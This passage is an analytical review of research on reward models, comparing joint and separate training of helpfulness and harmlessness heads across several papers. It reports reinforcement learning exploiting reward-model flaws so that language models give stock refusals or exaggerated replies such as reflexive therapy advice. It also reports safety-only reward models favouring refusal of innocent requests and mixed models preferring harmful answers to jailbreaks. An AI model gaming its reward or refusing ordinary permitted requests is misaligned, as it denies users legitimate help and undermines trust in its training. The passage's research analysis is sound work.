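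Another test comes closer to comparing joint and separate training on equal data. Zhang and colleagues converted attribute ratings into preference data, without collecting new judgments, by treating the response with the higher total rating as the preferred one. With UltraFeedback and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 backbone, the preference head scored 52.9 when trained alone and 56.4 when trained jointly. The attribute head's score rose from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback and from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2.

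These gains can't come from additional raters, but all the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The preference head's improvement with UltraFeedback came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 36.7, which is worse than chance, to 49.6, which is about chance. The attribute head improved on chat and safety but lost six points on hard chat. With HelpSteer2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 54.2 to 73.3, while accuracy on chat fell from 55.8 to 50.7. A real benefit from sharing should be more consistent than this. The attribute head also has an advantage in the joint model that is unrelated to data, because the Bradley–Terry loss trains the backbone to rank responses, which is what RewardBench measures. The separate attribute model only learns to predict ratings.

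Zhang and colleagues also tested a baseline that averaged the scores of a separate preference model and a separate attribute model, so the separate design had the same labels as the joint one. They trained Gemma-2B models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and on the HelpSteer2 responses that also appear in that collection. They used each reward model for PPO and for best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses per prompt, and judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection.

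SMORM did best in both uses. The averaged separate models beat GRM in both, but in best-of-$n$ sampling they did worse than the separate preference model by itself. Zhang and colleagues say the weak attribute model lowered the quality of the average. SMORM's advantage didn't depend on averaging, since its preference head did about as well alone.

A plain average is a poor way to combine a strong model with a weak one, and another of their results shows how much the combination rule can matter. The attribute head on Mistral-7B scored 79.9 when they averaged its attributes equally. With the same backbone and the same two data sets, it scored 89.0 when a small trained network set the attribute weights for each input. This 9.1-point gain is about two thirds of the gain from joint training. Two separate models with a learned combination rule would be a stronger baseline than the separate models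 in the experiment.

### What happened to the individual attributes

The attributes in these experiments mostly agree, since people tend to prefer responses that are more helpful, correct and coherent. The results are therefore weak evidence about attributes whose labels conflict.

Verbosity and complexity are partial exceptions, since a longer or more complex response isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues examined these attributes on RM-Bench pairs in which both responses have the same style and only one is right. The separate attribute model scored the right response on average only 0.08 higher for helpfulness and no higher for correctness, while the differences in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29 across pairs. The joint model scored the right response on average 0.43 higher for both helpfulness and correctness, and the variance of the complexity differences fell to 0.11, so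 random differences in style no longer outweighed the differences in quality.

This explains why the average of the attributes became a better guide to preference, but it doesn't show that the scores for every attribute became more accurate. RM-Bench also has hard pairs, in which the right response is concise and the wrong one is detailed, and easy pairs, in which the right response is the detailed one. The separate model gave the right response a verbosity score 0.05 higher than the wrong one in both cases, so length hardly affected its scores. The joint model scored the right response 0.33 higher on hard pairs and 0.30 lower on easy ones. If a high score means a wordy response, the joint model scores verbosity in the wrong direction. If Zhang and colleagues reversed the scale so that wordy responses score lower, the joint model has learned the attribute and the separate one hasn't. Preference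 accuracy can't show which is true, so a developer who wants reliable scores for each attribute would have to compare them with new ratings of the same attributes.

SMORM also did better than the preference-only model when each was used to train a language model. GPT-4o compared answers to 500 prompts and, at the smaller data scale, preferred the language model trained with SMORM's preference head 75.7% of the time and the one trained with the preference-only model 23.8% of the time. At the larger scale, the figures were 71.3% and 28.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that training with SMORM improved all five attributes, while training with the preference-only model improved only complexity and verbosity. But they measured the attributes with SMORM's attribute head, which shares a backbone with the preference head used as the reward, so errors in the shared features could inflate both scores.

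### Helpfulness and harmlessness heads in *Pragma-VL*

*Pragma-VL* reports a comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two attributes that developers most often separate. The backbone was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 on both attributes. It also set each attribute's weight according to the request, from helpfulness alone for an innocent request to harmlessness alone for an explicitly dangerous one. The overall score that the reward model had to learn was the weighted sum of the two ratings, adjusted for disagreement between repeated ratings.

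The researchers trained the single-head, sequential and parallel designs that their theorem ranks. The table shows how often each design correctly ranked a pair whose labeled scores differed by at least 2 points.

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | – | – | 79.1 |
| Attribute heads first, combined afterwards | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| All heads trained jointly | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

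The appendix to *Pragma-VL* suggests that the 10.8-point gap between the last two designs, which looks like strong evidence for joint training, has a simpler cause. In the sequential design, the researchers froze the backbone and both attribute heads before they trained the small combining network. This network received only the two attribute scores and not the request, although the right weights depend on the request.

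Suppose one response is a helpful answer with a mildly harmful passage, rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the other is a bare refusal, rated −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. If the request is innocent and only helpfulness counts, the answer should rank higher, by 2 to −1. If the request is dangerous and only harmlessness counts, the refusal should rank higher, by 0 to −1. The combining network gets the same scores in both cases, so it ranks the responses the same way and is wrong in one case. The scores do contain a little information about the request, because GPT-4o was instructed to reserve a harmlessness rating of 2 for thoughtful refusals of risky requests. In the jointly trained model, the head for the weighted score takes the backbone's features as input, and these can represent the request itself.

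The results for the clearest pairs fit this explanation. When the labeled scores differed by 4 points, the full width of the scale, the sequential model's heads were right 96.5% of the time on helpfulness and 98.2% on harmlessness. Its weighted score was right only 86.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the joint model. Since both attribute scores were accurate, most of the errors probably arose when the network combined them. The lack of information about the request could explain the whole gap in weighted accuracy. Two separate models would avoid this problem if their combination rule took the request into account.

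The accuracy of the attribute heads is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how the model combines them. Joint training raised it by 2.0 points for helpfulness and 4.7 for harmlessness. But the amount of data again differed, because the sequential model's backbone learned only from 13,802 rated responses, while the joint model's backbone also learned from 7,853 preference pairs. The joint model's attribute heads were also trained on the pairs with the clearest ratings. On harmlessness pairs whose ratings differed by 4 points, the two designs were equally accurate.

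Access to the request through the backbone's features does not explain the 17.2-point gap between the single head and the joint model, because both had it. They also shared the same backbone and responses, but the single head was trained only on the weighted score, not on the two ratings behind it. This supports the idea that attribute labels are useful as extra training signals, even for a developer who wants only one overall score.

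The researchers then used each reward model to train the same language model by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o judged the results. For BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, two sets of risky requests with images, the table gives the win rate against the original model, so 50 means no change. SIUO tests whether a model gives safe responses when an image and a text are harmless separately but dangerous together. The original model gave a safe response to 38.8% of the items.

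| Reward model | BeaverTails-V, helpful / harmless | SPA-VL, helpful / harmless | SIUO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 13.9 / 29.1 | 8.0 / 29.1 | 41.9 |
| Attribute heads first, combined afterwards | 51.4 / 52.6 | 38.4 / 48.3 | 39.2 |
| All heads trained jointly | 62.7 / 67.9 | 87.2 / 87.9 | 63.5 |
| All heads trained jointly, no cold start | 58.5 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 53.0 | 59.9 |

The last row comes from a different experiment in *Pragma-VL* and is included because the joint reward model may have had an unfair advantage. The paper's full method begins with a "cold start", a stage of fine-tuning that makes the language model more sensitive to dangers in images. The figures for the joint reward model are identical to those for the full method, so they come from a language model that had the cold start. It is unclear whether the other two language models had one. Without the cold start,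 the joint reward model still does better than the sequential one on all the measures in the table, although its lead on harmlessness in SPA-VL shrinks from 39.6 points to 4.7. On MM-SafetyBench, another test set, the sequential reward model produced the more helpful language model, with a win rate of 56.4% against 52.7%.

The single head ranked 79.1% of pairs correctly, but training against it led to stock refusals. A moderately accurate reward model can therefore still have a flaw that reinforcement learning exploits. None of the reward models in this comparison has a separate backbone for each attribute. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so a bias in its ratings would have helped any reward model that learned that bias well.

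### Ten safety heads against one

*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ENCORE, a safety model whose ten heads share an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone. Each head predicts ratings for one safety rule, such as protecting privacy or not encouraging violence. A larger language model, Llama3-70B, supplied the ratings for about 70,000 pairs of responses. The single-head model used for comparison learned from people's preferences instead.

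ENCORE weights its heads by entropy, which measures how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the scale. Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. They therefore made the weight of head $k$ proportional to $e^{-H_k/2}$, where $H_k$ is the entropy of its ratings. If one rule's entropy is 1 higher than another's, it gets about 61% as much weight. The table shows the results on RewardBench's safety items.

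| Model | Innocent requests that should be answered | All safety items |
|---|---|---|
| One head, starting from Llama 3.1 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
| One head, starting from a Skywork reward model | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The weakest model scored barely higher than the 66.2 that a model would get by always preferring refusals. The fair comparison for ENCORE is with the single head that scored 82.7, because the ten-head model also started from the Skywork reward model, which had already learned from many preference pairs. Against that single head, ten equally weighted heads gained 2.8 points and the entropy weights added another 3.0, so choosing the weights well raised the score about as much as adding the heads did.

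The result did not fully hold on another backbone. With FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, ten equally weighted heads scored 77.7, below the 79.3 of a single head. The ten heads were right on 42.0% of the innocent requests, compared with 78.0% for the single head. All ten rules concern safety and none rewards a useful answer, which may be why the heads favored refusal so strongly. Li and colleagues report 83.1 for ENCORE on this backbone. But the five component scores they list average 87.3 and are identical to those for a five-rule version of ENCORE on the Llama 3.1 backbone. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the 83.1 is weak evidence.

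The designs also used different labels. The ten heads learned from a language model's ratings, while the single head learned from human choices. Training a single head on the sum of the ten ratings would show whether the improvement comes from the labels or the heads.

### Image and essay scoring

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator trained on three rewards using a critic, a network that predicts the reward the generator will receive. The critic's predictions of all three rewards were more useful when it had a small head for each reward than when it had one head for all of them, and the resulting generator scored higher on each reward. This is unsurprising because a single output has to be a compromise between the three rewards, as it does with pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Both versions of the critic share a backbone,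 so the experiment supports separate heads but doesn't test separate networks.

Automated essay scoring is a closer match, because researchers there have long trained both separate models for each trait and joint models for all of them. But the two kinds of model often differ in design. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) includes both among its baselines. One of its single-trait models is a support vector regressor, an older statistical method that compares essays by the short strings of characters they share. The joint model is a neural network that has layers for each trait and also uses the other traits' layers when scoring it. A difference in accuracy between these two could come from the type of model as easily as from joint training.

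*The Order Matters* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA models to score the components of an essay in three ways: separately for each component, on a shuffled mixture of all the components, and on one component after another. It argues that the last method makes the scores more coherent because the components depend on one another. Reward models could be compared in the same way, with the backbone and the labels held constant. However, the results for essays would be a poor guide to helpfulness and harmlessness, because a well-organized essay is usually better argued too, while a more helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually more harmful.

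## Helpfulness and harmlessness trained apart and together

Tanwar and Atanasova trained their 54 single-head reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The labels in HH-RLHF came from people, unlike the ratings in *Pragma-VL*.

Tanwar and Atanasova started from six pretrained language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes from the newer SmolLM2 family. From each one they trained a helpful-only reward model, a harmless-only reward model and a mixed single-score model, with three random seeds for each combination. They trained all the parameters for two passes over the data and kept the version with the best validation accuracy.

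The helpful-only and harmless-only models, or specialists, amount to the separate design without a combination rule.

### Requests that call for opposite responses

The table shows average accuracy over the six backbones on safety items from RewardBench. It covers XSTest, Refusals Dangerous and Do Not Answer. The last two are sets of requests that a chatbot should refuse.

| Test set | Right response | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
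|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, dangerous requests | Refusal | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, innocent requests | Answer | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Refusals Dangerous | Refusal | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 88.7 | 11.2 | 31.2 |

On XSTest, the harmless-only model almost always prefers refusing and the helpful-only model almost always prefers answering, whatever the request. When safe and unsafe requests count equally, the harmless-only model averages 52.2 and the helpful-only model 51.4, both barely better than guessing. The mixed model averages 75.0.

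The mixed model is the only one of the three whose choice depends much on the request. It preferred the refusal for 86.1% of the dangerous requests and 36.1% of the innocent ones, a difference of 50 points. The difference was 4 points for the harmless-only model and 3 for the helpful-only model. This is probably because the harmlessness raters mostly saw risky prompts and the helpfulness raters mostly saw ordinary ones. A model trained on one set can fit it fairly well without learning to recognize danger, but a model trained on both can't. Training on both attributes therefore helped here, even though the mixed model did worse than the better single-attribute model on every row of the table.

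The mixed model's caution varied across other tests. It preferred the harmful response for more than half of the requests in Refusals Dangerous and more than two thirds of those in Do Not Answer. On a fifth set, made up of offensive requests, it correctly preferred the refusal 87.0% of the time. Its scores on RM-Bench (84.0 where refusing is right and 57.8 where answering is right) were close to those on XSTest, but Tanwar and Atanasova trace RM-Bench's safety prompts to XSTest too, so this is not independent confirmation.

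The mixed model did almost as well as the helpful-only model on ordinary tests of quality. It averaged 50.4 across 17 test sets that Tanwar and Atanasova classify as helpfulness tasks, compared with 51.3 for the helpful-only model and 43.9 for the harmless-only model.

### What it would take to use the specialists

Two separate models would do much better than the mixed model if something told the developer which one to trust. Suppose a router sends every dangerous request to the harmless-only model and every innocent one to the helpful-only model. The average accuracy on XSTest would then be

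$$\tfrac12(98.7 + 91.4) = 95.0$$

This is 20 points above the mixed model, but it assumes that the developer already knows which requests are dangerous, and that is the difficult part of XSTest. A router that got every request wrong would score 8.6, the average of 11.5 and 5.8. If the router is right with probability $q$ for both kinds of request, and its errors are unrelated to those of the specialists, the accuracy is

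$$95.0\,q + 8.6\,(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the score is 51.8, so routing at random is no better than using one specialist. The score reaches the mixed model's 75.0 at $q \approx 0.77$. A router that is right 90% of the time would score 86.4.

HH-RLHF provides a simple way to train a router. Each comparison comes from either the helpfulness or the harmlessness collection, so a classifier could learn to predict the collection from the prompt. But it might learn to associate alarming words with the harmlessness collection. XSTest would reveal that mistake because it includes innocent requests that contain such words.

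Adding the two specialists' scores removes the need for a router but doesn't solve the problem. The specialists prefer different responses on at least 85% of requests of each kind, and in those cases the larger score difference decides which response gets the higher total. The sum is right on both kinds only if the harmless-only model favors refusal by a wide margin when the request is dangerous and by a narrow margin when it is innocent. The accuracy figures reflect only which response scored higher, so they can't show whether the margins differ this way.

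A multi-head model trained on the same comparisons would have the same problem, because its harmlessness head would also learn from mostly risky prompts and could come to favor refusal on every prompt. However, the shared backbone would be trained on both kinds of prompt, so both heads might be able to use features that detect danger.

### Backbone size and the balance of the data

Results differ widely between backbones, which the averages don't show. The table below gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it trained on, followed by results for the mixed model.

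| Backbone | Helpful-only, own data | Harmless-only, own data | Mixed, pooled data | Mixed, XSTest average | Mixed, Refusals Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 15.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 35.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 71.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 47.3 |
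| GPT-2 Large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 44.3 |

In the SmolLM2 family, mixing hurts performance less as the backbone grows. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest mixed model scored about 6 points below the specialists, and the largest scored about 1 point below them. Accuracy on Refusals Dangerous rose from 15.3 to 69.0. On XSTest, perfect routing between the 1.7-billion-parameter specialists would score 97.7, but a router would have to be right about 84% of the time to match the mixed model's 83.1, compared with 70% for the 135-million-parameter models.

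GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, since the Large models did slightly worse than the Medium ones. A backbone's size may therefore matter less than the quality of its pretrained features. The backbones here are all small compared with those common in reward models, which have 7 billion parameters or more, so the averages over six backbones probably overstate how much mixing would hurt the models developers train now.

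Imbalance in the pooled data is another possible cause of the mixed model's errors. Tanwar and Atanasova report using 161,000 comparisons and don't mention rebalancing them. By Touvron and colleagues' count, the same collection has 2.8 helpfulness comparisons for each harmlessness comparison, so a balanced pool could contain at most about 88,000 without repeating any pairs. A pool of 161,000 is nearly the whole collection, so the mixed model almost certainly trained on many more helpfulness than harmlessness labels.

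The mixed model preferred harmful answers in Refusals Dangerous and Do Not Answer, as one would expect if this imbalance pushed it toward answering. But on XSTest it made more errors by refusing innocent requests (36.1%) than by answering dangerous ones (13.9%), so the imbalance doesn't explain all of its errors. Training mixed models on equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison would show how much the imbalance explains.

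### The retention measure

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed training preserves only part of what the specialists learned. They base this partly on a measure called retention. It takes the items that at least one specialist gets right and asks what share of them the mixed model also gets right. If $H$, $S$ and $M$ are the sets of items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right, then

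$$\text{retention} = \frac{|M \cap (H \cup S)|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Retention is hard to interpret when the specialists are near opposites, because one or the other is then right on almost every item. On the dangerous requests in XSTest, the harmless-only model alone is right 98.7% of the time, so the union $H \cup S$ covers at least that share. Since the mixed model's accuracy is 86.1%, retention must lie between about 85.9% and 87.2%, and it can't add much information beyond the accuracy.

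The reported figures bear this out. The table compares the mixed model's accuracy with its retention, both averaged over the six backbones.

| Test set | Accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, dangerous requests | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| XSTest, innocent requests | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Do Not Answer | 31.2 | 32.6 |
| LLMBar, similar questions | 21.4 | 23.7 |
| Exact instructions, RewardBench 2 | 22.6 | 39.4 |

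The last two rows also show that a specialist can be right without having learned the relevant skill. In the LLMBar items, the wrong response is a fluent reply to a slightly different question. The harmless-only model scored 74.3 on these items and the helpful-only model scored 23.5, but harmlessness training is unlikely to have taught the model to follow instructions. The harmless-only model may simply disfavor detailed responses, since it was right only 17.8% of the time on an easy set that pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. This bias would help on LLMBar, where the more attractive response is usually wrong. If the harmless-only model has this bias, the mixed model's low retention on LLMBar reflects the loss of the bias rather than a loss of the ability to follow instructions.

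On the items that test exact compliance with instructions, all three models scored between 22.6 and 26.3, about what guessing among four responses would give. The mixed model's retention of 39.4% on these items looks like a large loss of skill, but there was hardly any skill to lose. When two models guess, at least one is often right by luck, and a third model that guesses is no more likely to be right on those items than on any others. If all three guessed independently, retention would be 25%.

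A better baseline would be a second specialist trained on the same data with a different seed. It would also miss some of the items that the original specialist got right, so the mixed model's misses would count against mixing only if there were more of them. Without such a baseline, the plain accuracies are better evidence.

### Separating the single score from the shared backbone

The mixed model uses one score and one backbone for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so Tanwar and Atanasova's accuracies can't show whether its errors come from label conflict or interference.

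Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) provide some earlier evidence on this point in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained the same three kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair contained one safe and one harmful response. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) reuses one of these reward models and identifies it as Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

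Siththaranjan and colleagues also changed the mixed model's output. Their distributional model gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. It is trained on the same pooled comparisons, with no record of which raters judged which pair. If raters disagree about a type of response, the model can give it a wide range. A developer can then rank responses by their average score or, more cautiously, by the score each has a 99% chance of exceeding.

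| Model | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmless-only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Mixed, one score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mixed, range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Mixed, range of scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The top three rows resemble Tanwar and Atanasova's results. Mixing lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 4.4 points, a larger drop than for SmolLM2-1.7B, so a larger backbone doesn't necessarily eliminate the drop. LoRA may have limited how far the backbone could adapt to both attributes.

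The bottom two rows use the same trained network and differ only in the rule for reading its output. Ranking cautiously cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. The backbone must therefore have learned to distinguish contested responses from uncontested ones, and much of the mixed model's weakness on jailbreaks came from the rule for turning that information into a ranking. This is a reason to give a shared backbone more than one output.

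It doesn't rule out interference, because 13.4% is still well above the harmless-only model's 3.7%. But 3.7% isn't a fair target, since a model that nearly always favors refusal would also do well on jailbreaks, and the harmless-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The experiment also includes nothing like XSTest's innocent requests with alarming words. The cautious rule could lead to refusals of many such requests without reducing accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

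A second measurement suggests that the labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for a single response. In the version of their model that gives each response a mean and a variance, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. If the prompts had always made clear which kind of rater judged a pair, combining the data should have added little disagreement.

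Their theory also explains how a mixed model settles such disagreements. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. Suppose a dangerous request has three candidate responses, and the raters rank them as follows:

- Helpfulness raters put the full answer first, a safe alternative second and a bare refusal last.
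- Harmlessness raters put the safe alternative first, the bare refusal second and the full answer last.

With equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the safe alternative wins 75% of its comparisons, the full answer 50% and the refusal 25%. The mixed model ranks the safe alternative first, which is a sensible compromise. With 2.8 helpfulness labels for every harmlessness label, the full answer wins 74% and the safe alternative 63%, so the model ranks the full answer first even though it is dangerous. The full answer overtakes the safe alternative when the ratio passes 2 to 1.

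This example assumes that both groups judge the same responses equally often. In HH-RLHF they mostly judge different prompts, so the balance of the data affects how the model scores responses to a risky request only as far as the model generalizes from one collection to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as half helpfulness and half harmlessness comparisons, which doesn't match Touvron and colleagues' count, so the balance their mixed model learned from is unclear.

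The direct test would be to train a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head on one backbone with the HH-RLHF comparisons, then compare each head's accuracy with that of a separate reward model trained only on the same attribute. Any loss in accuracy would come from sharing the backbone, since neither head would have to fit the other attribute's labels.

### Neurons that both attributes use

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for interference inside the networks. They studied neurons, the intermediate values that a transformer's feed-forward layers compute. For each reward model, they ablated the neurons with the largest activations, which means setting them to zero, and measured the change in accuracy. This lowered accuracy more than ablating random neurons or the neurons whose activations training had changed most, so they used the neurons with the largest activations for the rest of the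 analysis.

Ablation lowered the harmless-only model's accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points on average. It lowered the helpful-only model's accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its accuracy on safety tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the ablated neurons in each model promote the attribute it was trained on and suppress the other.

A simpler explanation for most of the gains is that ablation made the models' choices more random. On XSTest, it lowered the harmless-only model's accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusing is right and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering is right. Both changes are toward 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Any damage that makes a model's choices more random will raise its accuracy on a test where it was nearly always wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that ablation shrank the scores toward zero, which fits this explanation.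 A model that switched to favoring the opposite response would be stronger evidence of suppression. Among the harmless-only models, only GPT-2 Medium did so on XSTest, falling to 39.4% on dangerous requests and rising to 70.9% on innocent ones. Ablation changed almost nothing for GPT-2 Large.

The two specialists shared many of these neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. For sets of equal size, a 50% overlap means that two thirds of each specialist's neurons are also in the other's set, and a 30% overlap means that a little under half are.

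The random overlap is so high because the selected neurons cluster in the late layers. This baseline controls for that clustering, but not for the fact that both specialists started from the same pretrained model. Neurons that were already highly active in that model would tend to appear in both sets, even if neither specialist's training had changed their role. Selecting neurons by how much training changed them would reduce this problem.

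Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated three groups of neurons in the mixed model. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero in the mixed model | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Important to both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Important only to the harmless-only model | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Important only to the helpful-only model | 0.0 | −0.8 |

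The shared group is roughly twice as large as each of the others, but its size doesn't fully explain the difference on safety tasks. The mixed model clearly relies on the shared neurons for both attributes. This doesn't show that the attributes conflict, since a neuron that represents the topic of a request would be useful for both.

Ablating the harmless-only group had a small average effect, but it made the mixed model less likely to refuse overall. Accuracy on XSTest fell by 5.0 points where refusing is right and rose by 6.2 where answering is right. A drift toward guessing can't explain the rise, because the model already scored above 50% on those items. At least some of the mixed model's caution therefore seems to depend on neurons that matter for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

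To test for conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation in one model with its activation in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist in turn into the mixed model, and scored the result +1 if accuracy changed in the same direction both times and −1 if it changed in opposite directions. On safety tasks the average score was −0.500, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. If there were no ties, the two specialists' activations changed accuracy in opposite directions 75% of the time, compared with 31% for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.039, so the directions agreed about as often as they differed.

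Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that interference in the shared neurons is a key reason the mixed model is less accurate. The patching result doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The specialists prefer opposite responses on most safety items, so copying any influential part of each one into the mixed model should pull it in opposite directions. The result shows that training the attributes separately gives the same neurons different roles, but not that those roles compete in a model trained on both, which may have learned activations that serve both attributes. The measure also ignores the size of each change, so a shift of 0.1 points counts as much as a shift of 20.

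In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger networks, though they studied language models that write responses, not reward models that score them. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma on preference data, including the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. They then ranked neurons by how much training had changed their activations, which avoids most of the problem of shared ancestry.

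In Llama 2, the neurons that changed most in safety training also tended to change most in helpfulness training. The overlap with training for reasoning or information extraction was much weaker, so these neurons don't simply respond to any training. Chen and colleagues found about 15,000 neurons that were important to both safety and helpfulness. When they copied these neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into the safety-trained one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same tradeoff, with smaller changes.

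The training method may have encouraged the overlap. Chen and colleagues used a technique that learns only a multiplier for each neuron's activation, so training could strengthen or weaken existing neurons but not give them new inputs. Helpfulness and safety training therefore both had to use the neurons already formed in pretraining. Full fine-tuning is less restricted, so it could more easily develop separate neurons for each attribute. Like Tanwar and Atanasova, Chen and colleagues compared networks trained on one attribute at a time, so their patching results don't show how a network trained on both attributes together through separate heads would divide its neurons.

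## What developers chose and what their figures show

Anthropic used its HH-RLHF comparisons to train mixed single-score models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest is about 30 times the size of the largest SmolLM2 backbone that Tanwar and Atanasova tested, so it is better evidence about mixing at the scale of deployed systems.

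### Anthropic's mixed model

Bai and colleagues varied the training data from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000. The model trained only on helpfulness tended to prefer the more harmful response, and the model trained only on harmlessness tended to prefer the less helpful one, with accuracy far below 50% in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmless-only model was close to chance on helpfulness comparisons, so this reversal doesn't always appear.

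When trained on a mix of both kinds of data, a single model learned both attributes, and larger models lost less accuracy by doing so. The experiment may overstate the loss, because a model trained on equal shares of the two kinds learned from only 21,000 comparisons per attribute, while each specialist had 42,000. A developer who pools two datasets can train one model on all the comparisons in both.

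Changing the loss weights gave a similar result. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a mixed model may in effect classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. This agrees with the trend among the SmolLM2 models.

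Bai and colleagues also mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of summaries. Large models with one backbone and one head, trained on all the data, were as accurate as models trained on either part alone. Bai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual. For attributes that don't compete, a single head may be enough.

The more serious problem appeared during reinforcement learning. Early in the project, many of the language models gave the same exaggerated reply to any slightly sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues examined the scores separately for the two kinds of prompt and found that harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while helpfulness scores still had room to improve.

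They trace this partly to how they collected the harmlessness data. Raters tried to provoke the model and continued each conversation from the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a dangerous request. The model could easily learn to refuse flatly from this data, but it was hard for it to learn a better reply. Two separate reward models trained on the same comparisons would have had the same gap in their data.

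Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. With a single score, they had no combination rule to adjust, so they used the mix of prompts to help balance helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, again compares assistants trained on helpfulness data alone with assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and describes the latter as significantly more harmless.

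### Llama 2's two reward models

A year later, Meta used a separate reward model for each attribute in Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues justify the choice by citing the tradeoff that Bai and colleagues had found. But Bai and colleagues also found that the tradeoff shrinks as reward models grow, and Meta's had up to 70 billion parameters, so the earlier results gave Meta only a weak reason to use two networks.

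The table shows how often each model preferred the response that the annotators preferred.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model does better on its own attribute, but the gap is larger on helpfulness. On Meta's data, the safety model is 7.0 points behind on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model is 1.7 points behind on safety. For pairs in which annotators called one response "significantly better", the gaps widen to 16.1 points on helpfulness (80.7 against 64.6) and 4.4 points on safety (94.3 against 89.9).

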